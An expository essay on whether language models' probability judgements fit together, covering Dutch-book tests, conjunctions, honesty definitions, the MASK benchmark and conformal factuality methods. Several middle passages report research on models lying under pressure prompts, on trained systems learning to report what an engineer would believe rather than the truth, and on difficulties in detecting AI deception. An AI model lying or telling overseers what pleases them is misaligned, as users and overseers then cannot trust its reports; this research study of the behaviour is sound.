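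In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. An opponent can buy the two separate tickets from the model and sell it the combined one, for a sure gain of 0.0334 on three one-unit tickets, or about 0.011 per ticket. The smallest repair that makes the forecasts fit together is to raise the first two by that amount and lower the third by the same amount.

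The average profit per unit stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, with the other thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in between. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would therefore mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared penalties between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones again tended to be more accurate.

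Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once, including 16 conjunctions such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest". Adding the conjunctions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, which is more than the average guaranteed profit in the single-stock test. Extra claims can never lower this measure, because an opponent can ignore the extra tickets, so the researchers also compared sets of eight claims each. In some sets, four conjunctions covered every way in which one of the single-stock claims could be true, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that claim. In the others, the conjunctions belonged to different claims, and their probabilities didn't have to add up to any particular total. Profits were about 0.001 higher when the probabilities had to add up, and about 0.002 higher in a version with two days instead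 of two stocks. This shows that the model's probabilities for conjunctions often don't add up to its probability for the claim they divide, though it doesn't show that conjunctions are harder for the model than other related claims.

Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," increased the incoherence, in some cases by a factor of ten. If a remark like this pulls the probabilities of both a claim and its denial towards 0.7, the two probabilities will add up to more than 1. Random variation between answers explains little of the incoherence, since 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

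### One conversation or many

The incoherence almost vanished when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report a similar effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They asked about future events and checked the models' answers against three rules. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1, and an event should be at least as likely as anything that guarantees it. The last rule includes the upper limit on a conjunction's probability, because "A and B" guarantees A.

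When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models' probabilities allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules but have no record of their probabilities that lasts from one conversation to the next.

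This is plausible, but sharing a conversation also makes the test easier, because a model can match its later answers to its earlier ones, just as it can match a bet to a probability it has just stated. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.7 and its denial 0.5 in separate conversations. In a single conversation, it might give the claim 0.7 and the denial 0.3 if we ask about the claim first, but give both 0.5 if we ask about the denial first. Both pairs of answers are coherent, but the model's credence in the claim depends on the order of the questions. Asking the same questions in several orders would show whether the model had coherent credences all along or made them coherent as it answered.

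### Two routes to one conjunction

Tests of how models update their credences also test how they handle conjunctions. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a patient is ill, and assigns a test a 0.8 chance of being positive if he is ill and 0.2 if he isn't. Its credence that he is ill *and* the test is positive should be 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and its credence that the test is positive should be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. If it learns that the test is positive, its credence that he is ill should rise to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, by Bayes' theorem. If it moves to 0.7 instead, its credences don't fit together.

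Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured the "information processing gap", their term for how far an update departs from Bayes' theorem. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to use a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often led to better results on the task than exact calculation did. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' own probabilities for the evidence were wrong.

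In the patient example, if healthy people actually test positive 35 percent of the time, the right credence after a positive test is about 0.70. The model that moved to 0.7 was then incoherent but correct, and calculating from its mistaken 0.2 for that rate would have made its credence less accurate. This is compatible with the table of penalties above, where the agent improved by changing all three prices a little. Keeping some credences fixed and changing another to match them doesn't guarantee an improvement.

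When the prompt supplies all the probabilities, strong models that reason before answering can follow Bayes' theorem closely. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told the models how likely each experimental result was for each class. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from the correct ones after a few experiments, but recent models were almost exactly right when they reasoned first. In a game of twenty questions, where the models had to supply their own probabilities, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

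### Why full coherence is out of reach

To check whether a set of credences is coherent, we have to look for a probability distribution over all the possibilities that would produce those credences. The assistant's ten answers allow only 1,024 possibilities, but a hundred would allow about 10³⁰. The general problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as claims are added, and most experts think none exists.

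An agent can easily be coherent by picking one complete description of the world and being certain of it. It then prices every ticket at 0 or 1, and no opponent can guarantee a profit. But no agent with limited computing power can be coherent while also giving sensible credences to complicated claims that it hasn't had time to work out.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint that has had no outside peer review, Dragonevskiy (2026) responds by limiting the opponent to at most *k* claims at a time, connected by a simple rule of logic. With *k* = 2, the opponent can bet on a claim and its denial, or on one claim phrased in two ways. With *k* = 3, it can bet on A, B and "A and B". The opponent who exploited prices of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 needed three tickets to guarantee 0.20, a profit of about 0.067 per unit stake. If no opponent limited to *k* claims can guarantee more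 than *ε* per unit stake, Dragonevskiy says that the model "understands" the vocabulary to degree (*k*, *ε*). This is a generous use of the word, since a coherent believer in a flat earth would pass, as Dragonevskiy concedes.

Limited traders are practical because a hundred claims contain only 161,700 groups of three. But these traders can miss mistakes that show up only in larger groups. In the Werewolf game, a model gave six players a 0.6 chance each of being a werewolf, although exactly two of them were. A trader limited to three players can't guarantee a profit from this, because it would sell the model three tickets for $1.80 and might have to pay out $2. With four players, the trader can sell four tickets for $2.40 and pay out at most $2. So a model can pass every test with three claims and still have credences that don't fit together across a list of ten.

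Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had already limited the opponent in a different way in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their ideal agent sets prices for mathematical claims each day, with more time to think as the days pass. A trader beats the agent only if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent counts as rational if no trader can beat it using an amount of computation that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

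This standard allows for Talbott's sensible person, who hasn't looked up the trillionth digit of pi. The agent can price each possible digit at 10 cents until it has had time to work out the answer. It may lose some money to a trader who has already done the calculation, but no simple strategy can keep winning money from it forever. This guarantee concerns the long run, so we can't use it to determine whether an agent's prices for ten particular claims fit together today.

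### What the limited traders found

Dragonevskiy tested three small Qwen models and SmolLM3-3B, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each. For questions in the same format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit stake, below the 0.05 that the paper had set in advance as too low to matter. These tests included conjunctions, but a very confident model passes a conjunction test easily. If it is certain of A, B and "A and B", its credences fit together even if all three claims are false. The largest Qwen model was close to certain on almost every question, so its low score is weak evidence that it handles conjunctions well.

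The traders made much more profit when they could compare a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English about the same claim. Their average guaranteed profit from the smallest Qwen model was 0.15 per unit stake, which means its two prices for a claim differed by 0.30 on average. The paper's headline figure for incoherence comes from this result, so it reflects different prices for the same claim rather than a failure with conjunctions. The profit from the largest Qwen model was 0.064. That model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but not about which mountain was higher or which river was longer.

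Next, Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model to avoid losing money to traders limited to two claims. The median profit from bets on a claim and its denial fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model's credences stopped tracking the truth. Some settled at 0.5, and others became extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts. Training didn't improve the model's prices for conjunctions, which let traders make an average profit of 0.070 before training and 0.069 after.

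A second experiment added a squared penalty for inaccurate credences. Eight of ten runs were then stable, and the model answered 85 percent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83 percent for a model trained only on the facts. With the same settings, one run in four of the largest model fell to about 51 percent, close to guessing. Other settings avoided the collapse, but only in a few trial runs. So training can make small models more coherent about the kinds of claims it covers, if it also rewards accuracy.

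### Two authors who disagree

A model trained only to predict text could set different prices for bets on the same claim even if it predicted perfectly. Dragonevskiy proves this with an example of two authors, which we can apply to the bridge. Half the training texts come from an author who always says the bridge opened in 1932, and half from one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80 percent of the time, and the second 20 percent.

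If a question is in formal language, the probability that the first author wrote the text is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The best prediction therefore gives a probability of 0.8 that the text will go on to agree with 1932 if the question is formal, and 0.2 if it is informal. If we treat these as prices, an opponent can sell the model a ticket on 1932 for 80 cents in a formal conversation and buy one from it for 20 cents in an informal one. The tickets cancel out, and the opponent keeps 60 cents whatever the year was. In general, if the authors use their favourite styles with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2, the opponent is sure to gain *ρ* dollars from the two tickets.

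A model can give different answers about when a bridge opened depending on the user's style, even though the style is not evidence of the date. More data wouldn't fix this, because those answers are the best predictions of the text. The usual training penalty scores each prediction separately and never compares the model's answers to the same question written in two styles.

The same effect could be mistaken for a failure to handle conjunctions. Suppose the first author also gives the river's length as 300 kilometres, and the second denies that too. When asked in formal language, the model gives 0.8 to each claim and 0.8 to both together, which is coherent. But if we ask about the single claims formally and the conjunction informally, it gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The lower limit for the conjunction is 0.6, so an opponent can guarantee a profit of 40 cents. Researchers who test conjunctions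 should therefore keep the style of their questions the same, which isn't always easy because questions about conjunctions are longer.

The proof applies to a perfect predictor of text. Developers train assistants further, partly to give true answers, and this may reduce the effect of style. The differences between Russian and English questions are what we would expect if some of the effect remained, but they could have other causes.

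### A false belief, a bad measurement or no belief?

If a model's credences break the laws of probability, at least one of them is mistaken, though we can't tell which from the incoherence alone. But this assumes that the numbers we measured are the model's credences.

A model's reported probabilities may be incoherent because they measure its credences poorly. In Zhu and Griffiths's explanation, the credences are coherent but the reports are too close to 0.5. We could recover the credences by reversing the distortion, so that a report of 0.34 becomes 0.3. We can test this explanation because the same correction should repair all the sums of probabilities. Measurements can also have cruder faults. Dragonevskiy had to discard a first set of results because one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. The cross-format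 bets exposed this fault.

But incoherence alone doesn't show that the measurement is bad. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that a decision maker can genuinely hold beliefs that don't fit together as probabilities. The model may really act on credences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60.

It is also possible that the model has no beliefs to which the laws of probability could apply. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being "arational". Something is arational if standards of rationality don't apply to it, as with a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she is subject to those standards and fails to meet them.

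Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, there is something wrong with believing that you are, but not with imagining it. The internal states of a model trained only on text have the job of helping it predict text, and a state can do that job even if it represents the world wrongly. They conclude that such states aren't beliefs. But if developers then reward the model for truthful answers, its states can acquire the further job of being true. So the requirement to be coherent applies to some language models but not others.

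This view gives a sensible result in the case of the two authors. A pure text predictor that answers 0.8 and 0.2 is working correctly, while an assistant trained to tell the truth is making a mistake if it gives the same answers. The view's weak point is its claim that training for truthfulness makes truth the standard for a state, since the people who rate answers can only reward what *seems* true to them. Unlike a betting account, the view also allows two models that accept exactly the same bets to differ in whether they have beliefs, because developers trained them differently.

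On a betting account, having several prices for one claim threatens belief more than incoherence across claims does. If a model's price for "the bridge opened in 1932" is 0.52 in one format and 0.50 in another, we can say that its credence is about a half. If the prices are 0.8 and 0.2, there is no single price to identify with its credence. By contrast, an agent who always prices A at 0.90, B at 0.90 and "A and B" at 0.60, however we ask, has three definite credences, even though they don't fit together.

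### When the conversation grows

An instance's credences can also change as its context gets longer, even if it learns nothing new. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as this happens. They used multiple-choice questions designed so that any option a model chose was correct, so a model couldn't do badly just because it didn't know the answer.

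Size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped. However, models with that training also made more logical mistakes, which Tsujimura and colleagues take as a sign that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent text don't always go together.

A model's own answers can also shift its credences. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and its probabilities drift at first. A coherent agent can change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. If its credence is 0.7 now, its expected credence after its next answer must also be 0.7, because an agent that expects to become more confident should already be more confident.

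*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which the model secretly chooses a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers found that the target shifted as the game went on. Suppose a model says that its animal is a mammal, then that it can truly fly, and then that it isn't a bat. Any two of these answers are compatible, but no animal fits all three. The model may have changed its target, or it may never have chosen one and given a plausible answer each time.

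An assistant that answers ten questions in one conversation might have a credence of 0.92 in its first answer when it gives it, but only 0.85 by the time it reaches the tenth. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, it could believe each answer when it gave it and still not believe all ten at the end. To find out which claims it believes at the same time, we have to ask about all of them from the same point in the conversation, for example by making ten copies of the conversation at the end and asking about a different answer in each.

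## What does a model that states many beliefs commit itself to?

Suppose a user asks an assistant about an engineer's life, and it writes a page with fifty claims about her schools, employers, bridges and prizes, along with a warning that the page may contain mistakes. The user then asks whether it believes what it wrote, and it says yes. That "yes" could mean three different things, even if the assistant's credences are coherent and don't drift during the conversation. The table assumes that the assistant has a credence of 0.95 in each claim, regards the claims as independent, and has a threshold of 0.9.

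| Sense of "believes its answer" | The bet | Does the assistant accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in each claim | 90 cents for a dollar ticket on any one claim | Yes, the ticket is worth 95 cents |
| Package of bets | $45 for fifty such tickets, one on each claim | Yes, they return $47.50 on average, with about a 96% chance of at least breaking even |
| Belief in the conjunction | 90 cents for a dollar ticket on the whole page | No, the ticket is worth about 8 cents |

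The phrase is ambiguous because "its answer" can refer to fifty separate claims or to one long claim that joins them all. A magazine that plans to print the page without checking it needs the assistant to believe the joint claim.

Readers can't tell from the warning which sense the assistant has in mind. An answer "may contain mistakes" whenever the assistant is less than certain of it, so the warning is compatible with belief in the conjunction. If the assistant had copied all fifty claims from one source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it could have a credence of 0.95 in the whole page and still give the warning. "This page contains at least one mistake" is a much stronger statement. If the claims are independent, the assistant's credence in that statement is about 0.92, so it believes it too, like the author in the preface paradox. Telling readers to expect two or three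 mistakes would be more useful. If a company prints the same warning under every answer, readers learn nothing from it about any particular answer.

Like Professor X, the assistant can't dismiss every critic by saying that it expected some mistakes. If the user doubts the birth year, the assistant should give its evidence or withdraw the claim. So a sensible reading of the page is that the assistant is committed to each claim, but not to all of them being true together.

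### Honest answers that can't all be true

We might hope that honesty would settle what the assistant should say. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a precise definition. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the agent thinks most likely. In symbols, if the question is about a quantity *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when

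Pr(*Y* = *y*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′)

for every other possible value *y*′, where Pr stands for the agent's own credences given what it has observed. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even on the rare occasion when they are wrong.

An honest answer in this sense need not be something the agent believes. If the assistant's credences for a bridge's opening year are 0.4 for 1932, 0.35 for 1933 and 0.25 for 1934, the honest answer is 1932, though that is probably wrong. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for requests for a best guess. They recognise that we might be asking for something else, such as a value the agent believes outright, its credences, or the expected value, and say that these requests need other definitions.

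The definition applies to one question at a time, and honest answers to several questions can conflict. Suppose the assistant has an old directory with addresses for a firm's three offices. It has been told that exactly one office has moved, and has no evidence about which. Each address then has a 2/3 probability of being current, so if we ask about each one separately, the honest answer is "current" every time. But the assistant has been told enough to rule out all three being current, so if we ask whether they all are, the honest answer is no.

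The probabilities are the same as in the race with three equal horses, where each horse will probably lose. With a threshold of one half, the assistant believes each address is current. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes all of these beliefs without changing the assistant's honest answers.

Asking for the whole list at once might make the assistant more consistent. The most likely lists each mark one address as out of date and the other two as current, and each list has a probability of 1/3. But any such list includes an answer that would be dishonest on its own, because the assistant thinks the address it marked as out of date is probably current.

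Which list is better depends on how we score the answers. If each right answer earns a point, saying "current" three times earns two points. Calling one address out of date and the other two current earns three points a third of the time and one point otherwise, an average of 5/3. But if only a fully correct list earns anything, saying "current" three times always fails, while calling one address out of date succeeds a third of the time. The assistant could avoid the choice by saying that each address is probably current and exactly one isn't, but only if the question allows that reply.

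### Paying for a best guess

A scoring rule gives an agent a score based on what it said and what turned out to be true. For a question with a short list of possible answers, we can elicit the one the agent thinks most likely by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. But Friedl and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Claudio Heinrich that no scoring rule elicits a most likely value in general.

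The problem arises for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.1 that a river is between 300 and 300.1 kilometres long, and 0.9 that it is between 310 and 320, spread evenly within each range. Probability is most concentrated in the first range, so the most likely value lies there. But no exact length has a positive probability, so a reward for being exactly right gives the assistant no reason to prefer one answer to another. If we instead pay for any answer within a kilometre of the truth, an answer near 300 wins with probability 0.1 and an answer of 315 wins with probability 0.18, so the assistant should say 315. Paying only for answers within 100 metres would solve the problem here, but another agent's credences might have a peak too narrow for that rule. Heinrich's proof shows that more sophisticated rules fail too.

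Credences are easier to elicit, for example with de Finetti's squared penalty. In the case of the three addresses, stating 2/3 for each gives a total penalty of 2/3 whichever office has moved, while stating 1 for each gives a total penalty of 1. But three credences of 2/3 are compatible with any credence from 0 to 2/3 that all the addresses are current, so we have to ask about the conjunction separately to learn that the assistant's credence in it is 0.

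A good scoring rule rewards honesty while someone is scoring the answers. Friedl and colleagues want a system that stays honest when nobody is scoring it, and they prove that feedback on its behaviour can't guarantee this. Suppose a human engineer trains a system to judge whether computer code is correct. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would think so. If the engineer never makes a mistake during training, both policies get perfect scores. They give different answers later, when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern the system can learn, a fully capable system will learn to report what the engineer would think.

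The theorem allows for training methods that somehow favour honest systems over equally capable dishonest ones. But it gives us a reason to be careful with long answers in particular. People who rate an answer containing fifty claims may check only a few of them, and may mark down a list that visibly contradicts itself. A system that learned to please them could label two of the firm's three addresses current and the third out of date, even if it had no more evidence against the third than against the others.

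### Looking for lies one claim at a time

On the usual definition, someone lies if she says something she believes is false and means her audience to accept it. The assistant doesn't lie when it calls any one of the addresses current, because it thinks that is probably true. But it is certain that the three addresses are not all current, so it lies if it says "all three addresses are current" and wants the user to believe it. A bare list headed "Current addresses" could be read as three separate claims or as a single claim about all three. So before we can test a long answer for lies, we have to decide whether it makes many claims or one.

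In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test one claim at a time. They wrote about 1,500 examples, each with a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by having it write a press statement for a client who would prefer a different figure. In separate prompts, they also ask the model about the claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they ask two more questions about related details. Another model then identifies the answer in each response. If the answers to the neutral questions agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contrary statement under pressure counts as a lie. If they disagree, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and don't count a lie.

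This test separates lying from being wrong, which many earlier tests of honesty failed to do. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to be less honest. No model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. The reported lying rates range from about 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, though these models date from early 2025 or before. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's verdicts 84 percent of the time.

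A belief in this sense is a stable answer, which is different from a high credence. A model that always gives its best guess will answer "current" all three times, whether its credence is 2/3 or it is certain. But if a model with a credence of 2/3 answers randomly, giving "current" with probability 2/3, its three answers will agree only a third of the time, and Ren and colleagues will usually find no belief.

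The assistant with three addresses would also pass the test, because its statement about each address would match its answer to a neutral question. We would catch it claiming that all three are current only if we included the conjunction as a separate claim. Ren and colleagues leave out lies of omission, so an assistant that listed the addresses without mentioning the move would pass too.

### When a contradiction isn't a lie

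A model can contradict its earlier answer without lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they use MASK to illustrate two of the reasons.

The first is role-play. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent at a facility where documents may have gone missing, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but its reply also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his face calm, as a short story would. It is hard to say that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK includes no neutral questions for this kind of example, because the prompt supplies the facts. The supposed belief is therefore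 part of the same story as the supposed lie. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in ordinary use. All but one judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. But Ren and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure how often models lie overall, and a few doubtful cases matter less for that than for training a lie detector.

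Smith and colleagues' second reason is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But when they gave it characters from MASK and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. They suggest that the Qwen prompt really changed what Gemini believed it was. If so, Gemini was sincere when it said "I am Qwen", even though it would have said something else in another conversation. As with bets, we can't call either of two instances dishonest just because they differ.

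It is also hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may mislead its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. To tell whether it is trying to change the owner's mind, we would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A model's false statement could likewise be a trained habit. Smith and colleagues consider looking only for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intention. That is easier, but we still have to know what the model believes when it speaks.

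They also point out that all of a chatbot's actions are utterances. We can catch a person in a lie when she says the ice is safe and then walks around it. But when a chatbot contradicts itself, neither statement is obviously its real opinion. This is one reason to prefer bets that have consequences within a task. If a model lists three addresses as current and then books a courier to check them, it has shown that it doesn't rely on all three being current.

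### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Stating a claim normally presents it as one's own belief, so we don't need a courier to find out whether speakers believe what they say. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, though it could easily be true. It sounds absurd because the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining and then denies that she believes it.

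A long answer with a strong warning comes close to this. If the page is a single assertion that all fifty claims about the engineer are true, adding "but I don't believe that all of this is true" makes it Moore's absurd sentence. If the page is fifty separate assertions, the warning is sensible, because the assistant believes each claim and denies only that it believes their conjunction. Most of us would see nothing wrong with the page and its warning, which suggests that we read long answers as many assertions. This reading becomes less natural as the list gets shorter. "The bridge opened in 1932 and the river is 300 kilometres long, but I don't believe both" sounds nearly as odd as Moore's sentence.

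In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether language models understand this connection. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences like Moore's, based on 200 everyday claims, and asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than flat contradictions, as people do. They also accepted sentences more often when Robin was only reading them aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning turned on, the worksheet context raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points on average, but acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6.

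The researchers then described situations that Robin might be in and asked the models what she would say in each. Most models had her assert only what she believed, even when her evidence pointed the other way. In separate prompts, they told the models what Robin had said and asked which situations she might be in. The models often included situations in which, according to their answers to the first prompts, she would never have said it. With reasoning, they included 27 to 58 percent of such situations, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work it out from what Robin must believe. In their written reasoning, Claude and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases, which supports this conclusion.

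The experiments are about a fictional speaker, so they don't show whether the models believe their own assertions. But they do weaken one piece of evidence we might have relied on, the agreement between a model's statements and its reports of belief. A model that recognizes Moore's sentence as bad will avoid writing "the bridge opened in 1932, but I don't believe it", whatever its credence that it opened then, so the agreement could be a matter of style.

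### What "I believe this" leaves out

Even if we trust the assistant when it says "I believe this" about its page on the engineer, we still don't know its threshold for belief. It might use "believe" for anything more likely than not, or only for claims on which it would bet at a hundred to one. In the first case, a page of fifty claims it believes could easily contain twenty mistakes.

We also don't know which stakes the report applies to. An assistant might rely on its memory of a drug's usual dose in a quiz, but not when a nurse is about to inject the drug. If belief depends on the stakes, as Weatherson thinks, the nurse learns very little from a sincere "I believe this" in the quiz. If belief is a default that gives way when mistakes would be serious, the assistant can truthfully repeat the report to the nurse and still advise her to check. Either way, she needs to know what the assistant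 would rely on in her situation.

And "this" can refer to the last sentence, to each sentence or to the page as a whole. The user could ask which is meant, but asking for the numbers is simpler. For the engineer's page, the assistant could say that it gives each claim about a 95 percent chance, expects two or three mistakes, and gives the whole page about an 8 percent chance of having no mistakes. These three figures correspond to the three senses of joint belief. Their accuracy depends on how well the assistant can report its credences, though in the strongest models a stated probability predicts choices about a single claim fairly well.

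### A probability for the page, or a shorter page

A reader can ask the assistant directly for the probability that everything on the page is right. The assistant can then allow for claims that share a source, whereas a reader who multiplies fifty separate probabilities can't. But for a long page the answer will usually be low, and a reader who learns that the page has an 8 percent chance of being free of mistakes still doesn't know which claims are wrong.

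Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, automatically break a model's answer into separate claims, score each for how reliable it seems, and remove those below a cutoff. One way to score a claim is to have the model answer the question five more times and count how often the claim comes up again.

The cutoff comes from earlier answers that people have checked. Suppose we have 19 of them and want at least an 80 percent chance that every claim left in a new answer is right. For each checked answer, we find the lowest cutoff that would have removed all its false claims. We sort these 19 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the sixteenth. If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places: below all 19, between any two neighbours, or above them all. The cutoff we use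 is high enough in 16 of those places, so the chance that every remaining claim is right is at least 16/20, or 80 percent.

This method works whether or not the claims are independent, so it avoids the hardest part of estimating a conjunction. It also works if the scores are poor, though we have to remove more true claims to get rid of the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4 with three kinds of questions, 50 of each. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25 percent to about 80 percent, with about half of the claims removed. For mathematics problems, it rose by about 15 percentage points from about 75 percent, with only a tenth of the claims removed.

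The 80 percent is an average over questions. If four in five questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure ones, the method could get every famous person right and every obscure one wrong and still meet its target. In that case, 80 percent would badly overstate the probability that a page about an obscure engineer is right. An assistant that judges its own answers well could give a more useful figure for that page, but without a guarantee.

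An empty answer also counts as correct, since it contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given reference texts and found that strict targets often left answers nearly or completely empty. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how often those answers are entirely correct. A system that meets an 80 percent target by leaving 80 percent of its answers blank and getting the rest wrong would score zero on the second measure. They also found that the guarantee broke down when new questions differed from the checked ones or when the material contained distracting information. Another successor, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), keeps the same joint standard, under which one false claim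 among those kept makes the whole remaining answer incorrect.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims are right. This suits readers who, like someone holding a package of bets, can tolerate a few mistakes on a long page. In their tests, though, relaxing the standard this way helped only a little.

None of these guarantees shows that the model believes the claims left on the page. They depend on people's checks of other answers, and would hold even for a model with no beliefs. The developer who chose the cutoff can vouch for the rate of correct pages, but that rate doesn't show whether the model would bet on a particular page.

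Removing claims also works poorly for the three addresses. Nothing distinguishes them, so the best the method can do is keep one at random, which will be current two times in three. If every question were like this, the method could reach 80 percent only by giving a blank answer at least two times in five. The assistant is certain that exactly two of the addresses are current, which would be worth telling the user. Mohri and Hashimoto's general theory allows for that answer, since it covers any way of making an answer less specific, such as replacing "1932" with "the 1930s", but the version they tested can only delete claims.
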